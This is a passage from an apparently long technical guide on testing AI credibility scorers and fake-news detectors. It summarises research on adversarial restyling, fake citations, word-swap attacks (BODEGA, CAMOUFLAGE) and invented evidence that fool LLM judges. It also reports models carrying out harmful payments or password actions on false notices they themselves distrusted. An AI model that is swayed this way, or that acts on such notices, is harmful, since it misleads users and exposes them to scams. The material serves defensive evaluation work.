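$$s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{tone}} - s_{\text{citations}} + s_{\text{neither}} = 7 - 4 - 4 + 3 = 2$$

Adding up the effects of the single edits predicts a gain of 2, but the real gain is 4. Restyling a whole passage captures the effect of combined cues but doesn't show which cues raised the score. Five cues give 32 versions of each passage, so most testers will have to choose a few pairs of cues that they have some reason to think interact.

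### Correlations and stated reasons

The tester can instead measure the features of unedited passages and look for those that correlate with high scores. This method takes less effort, works on real text and can screen dozens of features in an afternoon. But the features of real passages tend to occur together. The health agency page and the textbook extract have sober prose and references, and they are also right about colds. A scorer that scored passages only on the accuracy of their pharmacology would still give higher scores to passages with references.

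*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) provides both kinds of evidence about one system, Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across chatbots, and averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with the style score and 0.88 with the correctness score. These correlations suggest that correctness is important, though a little less so than style.

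The researchers then edited one chatbot's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, and by 96% when a model rewrote the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the content alone. One wrong fact in a long answer may deserve only a modest penalty, so these figures don't show how much weight the judge gives tone relative to accuracy. Still, the correlations gave no sign of such a large gap, probably because the judge's sub-scores move together. In 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, a single statistical factor loaded about equally on correctness, completeness and style.

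A tester can also ask the model why it gave a score. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave the homepages of 2,302 news outlets to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked the models to judge whether each outlet was reliable and to justify the verdict with keywords, then compared the verdicts with ratings of the outlets by staff at NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

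The models were fairly accurate on outlets at either extreme of credibility. They flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable, although GPT-4o mini also flagged a third of the reliable ones. On the 977 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check also rated, the models' ratings matched its "high" and "low" credibility ratings more than 90% of the time. The models were less consistent on "medium" outlets. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of them unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them about evenly.

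The models often gave keywords such as "local news", "factual reporting", "neutral language" and "transparency" for outlets they rated reliable, and "sensationalism", "bias" and "conspiracy" for the others. Loru and colleagues also asked for words that summarised each page's content, and these overlapped considerably between the two groups. The researchers took this overlap as a sign that tone and framing influence the ratings more than topic does.

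The keywords don't show whether that is true, because nobody changed the tone of a homepage to see whether its rating changed. The models also did nearly as well when given only an outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 was 0.78 with the address and 0.85 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.77 and 0.79. A model could therefore base its rating on what it had already learned about the outlet's reputation, then describe the page in words that fit the rating. All three models were also more likely to mark down reliable outlets on the political right than those in the centre or on the left, and a keyword like "bias" might reflect that tendency. A paired edit could separate these possibilities by replacing the outlet's name, or by keeping the name and rewriting the headlines in a calmer tone.

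A model's stated reasons for its scores are sometimes accurate. In case studies from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model judge openly favoured answers with citations, including fake ones. It also scored answers higher when it was told that they had been refined, but its explanations never mentioned this. Stated reasons are therefore good candidates for paired edits, but cues missing from a model's explanations may also affect its scores.

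### Web passages that disagree

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is the best-known attempt to apply these methods to retrieved passages. To build its dataset, ConflictingQA, the researchers had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They had two models label each page's position and kept only the pages on which both agreed. From each page they took the most relevant stretch of about 365 words. For LLaMA-2 Chat, one of five models tested, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

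The test gives a model the question, one passage that supports "yes" and one that supports "no", and records its answer. A passage's win rate is the share of its opponents against which the model sides with it. For a passage $p$ on question $q$, with $O$ the set of passages on the other side,

$$\mathrm{WR}(p,q) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{the model's answer to } q \text{ given } p \text{ and } o \text{ agrees with } p\bigr]$$

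The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A passage that beats six of eight opponents has a win rate of 0.75. Each pair appeared in both orders because models tend to favour a particular position. Each passage had to be compared with at least five others. The prompt instructed the models to use only the text provided.

Wan, Wallace and Klein first looked at correlations and found that readability, vocabulary, sentiment and the other stylistic measures predicted a passage's win rate poorly. They then edited the passages and, as a control, added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or making the text more neutral had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, even though the sentence contributed no evidence. They concluded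 that models rely heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

This result suggests that the invented antibiotics trial would gain nothing from its scholarly look, but the test has limits. The control line is three words long, so it can't cancel the effect of a much longer edit. The passages also had no web addresses or dates, which a scorer might respond to if it sees them. *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning* (Chiang and Lee) examines such cues, including a page's publication time, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines which sources models prefer when facts conflict. A tester whose scorer receives addresses, dates or similar fields should edit them too.

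The finding that references don't help a passage win an argument doesn't show whether they raise its credibility rating, because a win rate isn't a credibility score. Wan, Wallace and Klein also asked the models to rate single passages from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, and the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. They took this to mean that models can't express in words what convinces them, so they concentrated on win rates. But a prompted scorer depends on exactly that kind of rating, so the ratings matter more to its builder than the win rates do.

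### Citations in front of a model judge

Most other evidence about citations comes from language models that judge chatbot answers. Ye and colleagues took 150 pairs of answers, had a model insert a fake citation into one answer of each pair, and checked whether each judge still made the same choice. Judges sometimes change their choice even when the pair is unedited, so the researchers also measured how often each judge repeated its choice on unedited pairs. The citation might explain the difference between the two rates.

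| Judge | Same choice on a plain repeat | Same choice after a fake citation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With 150 pairs, the differences for Claude-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could easily be chance, but ChatGPT's is unlikely to be. Fake web addresses affected the judges less than invented quotations and book references did.

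Emotional language had a larger effect than citations on most of these judges. On a separate set of factual questions, the judges repeated their choices at least 97% of the time when the answers were unchanged, but only 65% to 80% of the time after a model rewrote an answer in an emotional tone. Lengthening an answer lowered this rate by only 2 to 11 points. The emotional tone counted against an answer, since the judges became less accurate when the better answer was rewritten this way and more accurate when the worse one was.

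Feuer and colleagues tested how references affect GPT-4o-mini's scores and describe model judges as robust to this kind of manipulation. In one version, they added a list of genuine references on the general subject to the end of each answer. In another, they chose five to seven references to suit the question and distributed them through the text. Scores fell by 49% and 48%, respectively, so the judge did react strongly to references, but in the opposite direction from the one a manipulator would want. Its output often described the citations as "unnecessary" and gave them as the reason for a lower score.

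This doesn't show that the judge has learned to treat decorative references as unreliable. Arena-Hard-Auto instructs the judge to prefer concise answers, and a list of references makes an answer longer. The experiment had no control edit of equal length, so the loss could come from the length, the irrelevance or the references themselves. The penalty might disappear in a credibility scorer, which usually has no instruction about conciseness.

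### Form of address, ratings and actions

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter machine-written items about elections, health, finance and other subjects. With the topic and event held fixed, the model accepted 90% of items written as third-person reports and 45% of those written as instructions to the reader. Someone building a scorer might conclude that a journalistic form doubles an item's chance of being believed.

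However, an item was accepted only if the judge estimated that it would feel credible to an average reader, with a score of at least 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also expected people to share it. Every report and instruction could therefore have met the credibility threshold, and the difference in acceptance (90% of reports and 45% of instructions) could have come entirely from whether the judge expected people to share them.

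Most rejections in the main collection appear to have resulted from the sharing criterion. Of 10,794 items, the judge predicted that people would share 77.4% and accepted 76.0%, so only about 1.5% of all items failed on credibility alone. Two annotators who rated 180 of the items for trustworthiness on a five-point scale also saw little difference, giving accepted items an average of 3.24 and rejected ones 2.95. The form of address may well affect credibility scores, but testing this would require recording the credibility score separately.

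Another experiment in the paper comes closer to a clean paired edit. Kanaan and colleagues took 395 false notices requesting an action, such as making a payment or going to a changed location. They added typical signs of a scam (spelling mistakes, a generic greeting, urgent wording, stray capitals) without changing the claims or the requested action. Five models rated each notice from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked the model to carry out the action with simulated tools.

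| Model | Rating, original | Rating, with scam cues | Harmful action, original | Harmful action, with scam cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.97 | 1.68 | 77% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.47 | 1.43 | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.32 | 1.92 | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.00 | 1.36 | 77% | 68% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 1.41 | 1.02 | 28% | 21% |

The edit lowered the average rating by 0.96 points on a 1-to-7 scale, or 16% of the range. It lowered the rate of harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Gemini's rating fell least, but it was already near the bottom of the scale. These ratings depend on surface features, since adding a spelling mistake to a notice about a false deadline doesn't make the notice any more false.

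The models often acted on notices despite giving them low ratings. On a set of 196 false notices, the five models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases they had themselves rated 3 or lower. Much of this happened because the user had explicitly requested the action. When the user only forwarded the notice and its details and left the decision to the model, the rate for distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. Harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common when the models were not asked for a rating, mostly in cases involving payments or passwords.

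Acting on a notice that asks for a payment is different from repeating a claim in a passage about colds, but a builder still shouldn't assume that a model which rates passage E at 2 will keep the invented trial out of its answer. Anyone who measures both ratings and answers should also run some trials without the rating step, because rating a passage can change how the model answers.

### Why the findings differ

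*ConflictingQA* suggests that references have little effect on models' judgments, *Justice or Prejudice?* that they make models favour an answer, and *Style Outweighs Substance* that they make models mark it down. Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye and colleagues counted every change of choice, in either direction, so a judge that marked down answers with pointless citations would lose consistency in their table just as an overly trusting judge would. Their case studies do show judges moving towards the cited answer, but the table alone doesn't show how often that happened. The results of *Justice or Prejudice?* and *Style Outweighs Substance*, both on chatbot answers, may therefore be partly compatible.

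The task probably explains more. The scam-cue experiment tested the same edit in two tasks, and ratings changed much more than actions. ConflictingQA found little relation between ratings and win rates, even on unedited passages. It is therefore risky to apply a finding about answers to a scorer that gives ratings. None of these studies measured how adding or removing references changes the credibility rating of a retrieved passage, which is what the builder of a scorer most needs to know. A tester could measure this with little effort by running the same edited passages through a rating prompt and through a contest like the one in ConflictingQA.

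It also matters whether the model is judging passages or answers. Readers expect a reference list in an abstract or an encyclopedia article, but it looks out of place at the end of a chatbot's reply to a casual question. A model judging answers also sees the question and usually a rival answer, so its verdict mixes helpfulness with truth. The penalty that Feuer and colleagues observed may therefore be weak evidence about how models score passages. But references didn't help in ConflictingQA either, which used passages, so the difference between passages and answers can't be the whole explanation.

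The edits with the largest effects mostly made the text worse. Sarcasm, emotional language and scam cues all counted heavily against a text, while adding references or making the tone more neutral helped slightly, made no difference or hurt. Models may penalise signs of unreliability more than they reward signs of authority. If so, a false passage that is tidy and sober in tone would already score near the top, which is a greater danger for a credibility scorer than one more citation raising the passage's score. Passage E would score 8 with or without its reference list, and the pharmacist's chatty tone might lower his score more than his lack of references does. The studies differ too much in task and scale to settle this, but testing every cue in both directions would.

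It is harder to assess how much the age of the models matters. Those in ConflictingQA date from 2023 and the judges in *Justice or Prejudice?* from 2024 or earlier. ChatGPT, the weakest of those judges, was the most sensitive to fake citations, but GPT-4o was more sensitive than the older GPT-4-Turbo, so there is no simple trend towards resistance. The scam-cue experiment includes a 2026 model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, but its ratings started too low to show much about its sensitivity. *Formality is Favored* (2024) suggests that larger models may not avoid the problem. When training texts contradicted one another, models learned more readily from formal, well-spelled text, and the preference was more evident in larger models. This finding concerns learning rather than rating, but a scorer that relies on what it learned could inherit the preference. All the figures from 2024 are most useful to a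 builder as a list of cues to test again on the model in use.

Relevance to the question is a confounder in many of these edits. Adding a statistic about colds adds more words about colds, and an added reference may repeat the question's terms in its title. This might partly explain the gains that Aggarwal and colleagues found from adding statistics and quotations in AI search. Relevance to the question can affect a credibility score only if the scorer sees the question, so the simplest check is to score the edited pairs with and without the question and compare the effects.

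If the scorer needs the question, the tester can measure how much each edit changed the match. Let $r_i$ be the change in similarity between passage $i$ and the question, as the retriever computes it, from the control version to the edited one. Then fit

$$d_i = \alpha + \beta r_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the difference that the line doesn't fit. The intercept $\alpha$ estimates what the cue does to the score when the match with the question stays the same. Suppose citations raise scores by 0.6 points on average, the edits raise similarity by 0.02 on average, and $\beta$ comes out at 20. Then relevance accounts for $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ points and the citation itself for 0.2. The estimate of $\beta$ is a correlation across passages, with the weaknesses of any correlation, and the retriever's idea of relevance may not match the scorer's. It is better to write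 the edits so that $r_i$ stays close to zero, for instance by choosing references whose titles share no words with the question.

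## Testing with styles swapped

A paired edit measures how much one cue changes a score, but a tester also needs to compare that change with the effect of whether the passage is true. If a scorer adds half a point for sober prose and subtracts six points for a false claim, tone will rarely lead to a wrong rating. To measure both effects, the tester can restyle whole passages, some true and some false, and score every combination of style and truth.

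### The four-cell test

The tester takes a true passage and a false one on the same question and writes each in a plain and an authoritative style. For colds, the true passage might explain that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and the false one might claim that they clear a cold in two days. The authoritative versions use neutral sentences and an orderly layout but add no claims. Passage E, the invented trial, can't serve as the authoritative version of the forum post because it adds a study, and fabricated support needs a separate test.

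Suppose the scorer returns these numbers.

| | Plain style | Authoritative style |
|---|---|---|
| True passage | 6 | 8 |
| False passage | 3 | 7 |

The style effect is the average gain from authoritative style, and the truth effect is the average gain from being true:

$$\text{style} = \frac{(8-6)+(7-3)}{2} = 3 \qquad \text{truth} = \frac{(6-3)+(8-7)}{2} = 2$$

Style changes this scorer's scores more than truth does, and the false authoritative passage (7) outranks the true plain one (6). Each of these facts implies the other, because subtracting the truth effect from the style effect cancels the other terms and leaves the false authoritative score minus the true plain score, here 7 − 6 = 1.

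The averages don't show that authoritative style adds 4 points to the false passage's score but only 2 to the true one's. The true passage scores 3 points higher when both are in plain style but only 1 point higher when both are in authoritative style, so the scorer is less able to tell them apart in authoritative style.

Plainly written truths are the easiest cell to leave out, since most collections of true text come from careful publishers. An ordinary test set contains mainly authoritative truths and plain falsehoods, which score 8 and 3 here, so the scorer looks perfect. Adding authoritative falsehoods, which score 7, reveals a problem, but raising the threshold to 7.5 seems to fix it, because the scorer then accepts only the 8. Only the plain truth, at 6, shows that the new threshold also rejects sound passages like the pharmacist's blog post. A test with only plain truths and authoritative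 falsehoods would be no better, because a scorer that gave all polished writing low scores would pass it.

A real test needs many questions. The tester calculates both effects for each question, then averages each effect across questions and computes its standard error. As with paired edits, the same model should write every version, including the plain ones. Computing AUC separately for each pairing of a true cell with a false one also helps. In the example, the overall AUC is 0.75, but the AUC for plain truths against authoritative falsehoods is 0.

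### News in borrowed styles

The best-known test of this kind is in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, by Wu and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite false news articles in the style of a mainstream outlet and true ones in the style of a tabloid, then ran 13 detectors on the rewritten articles. Ten of the detectors were trained, including several built on pretrained language models such as RoBERTa, and three were general language models prompted for a verdict. The articles came from PolitiFact (politics), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN (reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda). They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false articles.

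| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original → restyled | 87.40 → 76.17 | 74.05 → 71.00 | 82.12 → 52.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B, original → restyled | 63.15 → 33.24 | 53.54 → 25.79 | 70.97 → 32.64 |
| Average loss, ten trained detectors | 12.0 | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Average loss, three prompted models | 26.0 | 17.9 | 23.4 |

LLaMA2-13B had the largest loss, 38.3 points on LUN. With equal numbers of true and false articles, macro-F1 can fall below 33.3 only if more than half of the verdicts are wrong, so LLaMA2-13B did worse than guessing on all three restyled sets.

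All ten trained detectors' scores fell most on LUN. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the publishers in LUN's training and test sets don't overlap, so a detector can't reuse the house styles it has learned. The second is that LUN's false articles belong to genres with distinctive styles, which encourages a detector to rely on style. The first reason is doubtful, because they also report splitting LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets. Even without overlap, unfamiliar publishers would mainly explain errors on the original articles, where RoBERTa still scored 82. The second reason fits the results better. If style predicts the label very well in training, a rewrite that reverses the styles makes the detector's best cue point to the wrong label.

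That can't fully explain the results for the prompted models, which had no training set to learn from. Two of the three lost more on PolitiFact than on LUN. They presumably already favored mainstream prose. *Truth over Tricks* found that changes between formal and informal tone hardly affected prompted models, but imitating a tabloid probably alters much more than formality.

More capable models weren't always more robust to restyling. On restyled LUN articles, a simple convolutional network scored 66.3 and RoBERTa scored 52.5, although RoBERTa had scored slightly higher on the originals. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that pretrained language models overfit to style more readily.

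### Which articles caused the loss

The researchers restyled both classes at once, so a lower F1 could mean that detectors accepted false articles in a polished style or rejected true ones in a tabloid style. Suppose a test has 100 true and 100 false articles. One scorer accepts every true article and 80 false ones. Another rejects every false article and 80 true ones. Both have an accuracy of 60% and a macro-F1 of 0.52, but the first would pass many falsehoods to a RAG system, while the second would withhold many sound passages. Reporting the acceptance rate for each class would distinguish them.

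Wu and colleagues built four versions of each test set from two tabloids and two mainstream outlets, so their results allow a partial separation. These are RoBERTa's scores on LUN.

| True articles imitate | False articles imitate CNN | False articles imitate *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| *National Enquirer* | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| *The Sun* | 68.3 | 69.5 |

Changing the mainstream outlet makes a difference of about one point, and changing the tabloid makes a difference of 16. The false articles are the same in both rows of a column, so those 16 points come entirely from how the model classified true articles. They account for more than half of RoBERTa's 29.7-point loss. Much of the damage on LUN therefore came from real news rewritten in a tabloid style, although the paper's title refers to disguised fake news.

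Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three somewhat newer open models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on the same sets, again without training them. On the most damaging version of each set, accuracy fell below 50% for every model and dataset. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on LUN, for example, fell from 86.9% to 37.1%. The models' confidence in their answers stayed near 95%, so a system that sends only uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer would miss most of these errors.

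Singh and colleagues note that they would need separate counts for each class to tell whether the models had reversed their verdicts or failed on one class only. The overall accuracy does set a limit, though. With classes of equal size, the two error rates add up to twice the overall error rate:

$$e_{\text{true}} + e_{\text{false}} = 2 \times (1 - 0.371) = 1.258$$

Neither rate can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.258. LLaMA-3-8B misjudged at least a quarter of the true articles and at least a quarter of the false ones.

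The same study also compared articles with rewrites in four tones, using the same tone for both classes. Objective and neutral rewrites barely changed how well confidence matched accuracy. Sensational and emotional rewrites cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. GPT-3.5 wrote all four kinds, so the neutral ones act as a control and suggest that machine wording alone did not cause the damage. Sensational rewrites may still be unusual enough to impair these models on any task. Singh and colleagues propose checking this by having the models classify the same rewrites by topic.

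### Changing only the sentiment

Changing an article's tone alters less than rewriting it in a newspaper's whole style. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the PolitiFact and GossipCop test articles in positive, negative and neutral tones while keeping the facts, then counted how many verdicts changed in each class. The acceptance rates below are calculated from its counts for LLaMA-3.1-8B on GossipCop, with 792 articles in each class.

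| Version of the article | True articles accepted | False articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 79.5% | 74.6% |
| Positive | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Negative | 45.6% | 36.2% |

The neutral and negative rows give four combinations of tone and truth. Neutral tone raises acceptance by 36 percentage points on average, and truth raises it by 7. The model accepts 74.6% of false articles in neutral tone but only 45.6% of true articles in negative tone. On PolitiFact, truth has a larger effect than tone (31 points against 24), though that set has only 45 articles in each class. The model was already better at judging political news, and tone seems to matter most when a model has little else to base its judgment on.

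Macro-F1 barely reflects this, falling only from 54.4 on the original GossipCop articles to 54.3 on the negative versions. The share of true articles the model accepted dropped by 34 points, but it also caught many more false ones, and the two changes cancelled out.

A test can also miss a weakness because of the tones it uses. Tahmasebi and colleagues hypothesized that true news is more positive and false news more negative, so their main test made true articles negative and false ones positive. RoBERTa lost 21.5 points of macro-F1 on PolitiFact and 16.1 on GossipCop, while LLaMA-3.1-8B lost only 4.9 and 4.0. But LLaMA mistook false articles for true ones most often when their tone was neutral, not positive. The counts in the table imply that making true articles negative and false ones neutral would have lowered its accuracy on GossipCop from 56.8% to 35.5%. With positive false articles,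 its accuracy fell only to 50.4%. A tester should score both classes in every tone before deciding which combination is hardest.

Singh and colleagues found neutral rewrites nearly harmless. This apparent contradiction probably arises partly because their results combine the two classes, and the different models and rewrites may also contribute. In both studies, emotional writing counts against true articles.

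*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested the newest models of any study in this section, and its main comparison used only true articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories as hard news, with their core claims intact, had small and inconsistent effects. Similarly, in the table above, neutral rewriting left LLaMA's acceptance of true gossip articles at about 80%.

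Lai also read a sample of the errors and found that models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Subject matter can therefore lower a true passage's score even after restyling, so a four-cell test should include subjects that serious publishers often neglect. Because Lai didn't restyle any false articles, the experiment doesn't show whether these newer models would rate well-written falsehoods as credible.

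### Small edits and the BODEGA score

Other research tests classifiers by changing as little of the text as possible. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a framework for testing classifiers of hyperpartisan news, propaganda, rumours and factual claims. An attack program replaces words or characters and queries the classifier until the classification changes. In one example, it tried 26 versions of a sentence before finding that replacing "Despite" with "Given" stopped a classifier from labelling the sentence as propaganda. Larger models were often easier to mislead, and attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than on the older BERT.

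The organisers of CheckThat! 2024 Task 6, a shared competition, used the same framework with five datasets and three trained classifiers. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, describe the score that entrants tried to maximise. For an original text $x$ and an edited text $x^*$,

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x^*) = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}$$

Con is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 otherwise. Sem is a language model's estimate of how similar the meanings are, from 0 to 1. Char measures how similar the spelling is:

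$$\text{Char} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of character edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The number of edits is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The final score is the average over all texts. On hyperpartisan news, a standard word-swapping method changed 96% of the BERT classifier's predictions. The average Sem was 0.63 and the average Char was 0.97, giving a final score of 0.59.

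Full restyling scores low on this measure even when it preserves the meaning well. Suppose restyling a 500-character passage takes 325 edits, which gives a Char of 0.35. With a Sem of 0.80, the restyled passage scores 0.28 if the verdict changes, and even a perfect Sem would raise that only to 0.35. Swapping a few words might take 15 edits, for a Char of 0.97. With a Sem of 0.63, that version would score 0.61, although it preserves the meaning less well.

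The character term makes less sense for a scorer of retrieved passages than for a moderation system. Someone whose post has been blocked wants to publish nearly the same post, but the author of a false page has no reason to stay close to an earlier draft. A tester studying restyling should drop the term and report changed verdicts and preserved meaning separately.

High character similarity also doesn't guarantee that the meaning is unchanged. Deleting "not " from a 500-character passage on antibiotics takes four edits, for a Char of 0.99, and makes a true statement false, so the scorer's output should change. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, report that human reviewers of the Task 6 entries found that word swaps often changed the meaning of a whole phrase, and that the automatic similarity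 measures agreed poorly with human judgement. They also tried rephrasing by language models, but broke each rephrasing into small changes because the full versions differed too much from the originals to count as good examples.

In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of edit on the same four fact-checking systems that search for evidence. They rewrote short political claims and submitted them to each system. Each method had ten tries per claim, and its rewrites had to pass the same checks on meaning. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a wrong verdict.

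| System | Best word- or character-level method | Full rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| ICL (Qwen2-VL-72B with web search) | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| Verifact (GPT-4o-mini with web search) | 2.2% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 97.0% |
| Perplexity | 1.2% | 20.0% |

Full rewriting succeeded 46.9% of the time on average across the four systems, but the average falls to 30% without ClaimBuster, which was the least accurate on the original claims. Small edits hardly affected the other three systems, so a builder who tested only small edits would have thought those systems almost immune.

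Unlike a scorer that reads only the passage, these systems search for evidence, and a rewritten claim can mislead them by disrupting that search. The success rates can't be compared with the losses in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, which rewrote each article without feedback from the detectors.

### Checking that the claims survived

All these results hold only if the rewriting changed the style without changing the claims. If a model softens "antibiotics cure colds" to "some patients report feeling better after antibiotics", the new passage may be true and deserve a higher score. Wu and colleagues print one of their rewrites in an objective and professional tone beside the original. The rewrite changes the claims by adding "allegedly" to an accusation and replacing "just a month ago" with "not long ago".

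They used GPT-3.5 to extract the central claim from one version and judge whether the other version supported it, in both directions. Between 86% and 89% of pairs passed. They checked only the objective rewrites made for training, not the imitations of tabloids and mainstream outlets used in the attack. Tabloid imitations seem more likely to exaggerate, so the pass rate for the attack sets could well be lower. A check on the central claim also misses changes to secondary figures, dates and quotations.

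Human readers catch more, but they usually check only small samples. For the sentiment experiment, an expert compared 30 rewrites with their originals, ten in each tone. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only seven of the negative ones did, mostly because the model had altered quotations to fit the tone. Ten passes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3.1-8B as an automatic checker. It agreed with the expert at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They concluded it wasn't yet reliable enough to replace human checking.

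Bethany and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if it exceeded thresholds on two automatic similarity measures and GPT-4o-mini confirmed that it was coherent and kept the original's core claim. Three people rated 200 pairs, and the researchers set the thresholds so that no rewrite those people had rejected would pass. This also excluded many acceptable rewrites, which makes the reported success rates conservative. The checks wrongly accepted none of the 200 pairs, but they may miss errors on other pairs because the thresholds were set using these same ones. The raters themselves didn't always agree on whether a rewrite had kept the original meaning (Fleiss' kappa was only 0.61).

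When testing a scorer of truth, the most important check is whether rewritten text keeps its true or false label. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports such a check for claims rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Less than 1.5% of the claims rewritten with the other 15 switched between true and false. These rewrites added fewer than 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) per claim on average, so length can't explain much of their effect.

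A tester can adapt these methods to the four-cell test by first listing every claim in the source passage, including figures, dates, quotations and hedges such as "may". After the rewriting, a model can check each version against the list for missing or new claims. People who don't know the scores should read a sample from every cell, because some cells will probably have more failures than others. If one version fails, the tester should discard or repair the whole set of four. Otherwise the cells would cover different questions, and a difference in subject could look like an effect of style.

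Some rewrites will change a claim by mistake, but the tester can calculate the most they could have affected the result. If 12% of the rewrites changed a claim, they can account for at most 12 percentage points of a fall in accuracy. If accuracy fell by 30 points, at least 18 of those points must have another cause, but a fall of 5 points could be due entirely to faulty rewrites.

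## Testing with invented evidence

A scorer that ignored tone completely would pass every restyling test, because restyling doesn't change a passage's claims. It could still give a high score to passage E, the invented antibiotics trial. E sounds like research, but it also claims that a trial took place and reports the result. Fabricated studies, figures and expert statements add claims to a passage, and a scorer that can't check them may treat them like genuine ones.

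### One false sentence in three versions

Suppose a tester gives a scorer the same false claim in three versions.

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Antibiotics knock out a cold in two days. | 2 |
| Restyled | Antibiotic treatment resolves the common cold within two days. | 4 |
| With an invented study | A randomised trial of 412 adults found that antibiotic treatment resolves the common cold within two days. | 7 |

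The first two versions make the same claim, so the two extra points come from style. The third adds a claim about a trial, but it is also nearly twice as long as the second. The tester should therefore add a version as long as the third with no new claim, such as "Antibiotic treatment resolves the common cold within two days, so patients taking it recover in two days." If that also scores 4, the third version's other three points come from the invented trial.

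A chatty version that includes the trial tests whether the evidence raises the score without the authoritative style: "They tried antibiotics on 412 people with colds, and the colds were gone in two days." If this version scores 5, the trial adds three points in either style, and training that removed the whole effect of tone would still leave those three points.

A scorer is sometimes right to reward evidence, since a genuine trial makes a claim more likely to be true. The tester therefore also needs true sentences, with and without a real trial. Suppose "Antibiotics do not shorten the common cold" scores 5 alone and 8 with a real trial. The scorer ranks the true sentence above the false one when both have a trial (8 against 7) and when neither does (5 against 4). But it ranks the false sentence with an invented trial (7) above the true sentence without a trial (5), and a collection full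 of invented studies would contain many such pairs.

### Belief in 4,800 false claims

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested invented evidence on a large scale. They had GPT-4.1 write three false claims from each of 1,600 news articles on eight subjects, including health, sport and politics. Easy claims contain plain errors, medium ones mix accurate and false details, and hard ones stay close to the article but distort it. The model also wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim and revised them over five rounds to make them more credible.

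The models under test rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), with and without the evidence. They rated the claim rather than the passage, so the study didn't measure a credibility scorer in the strict sense. But a prompted scorer that reads a claim and its support in one passage has a very similar task. The table gives the average ratings for hard claims.

| Model | No evidence | First draft | After one revision | After three revisions |
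|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
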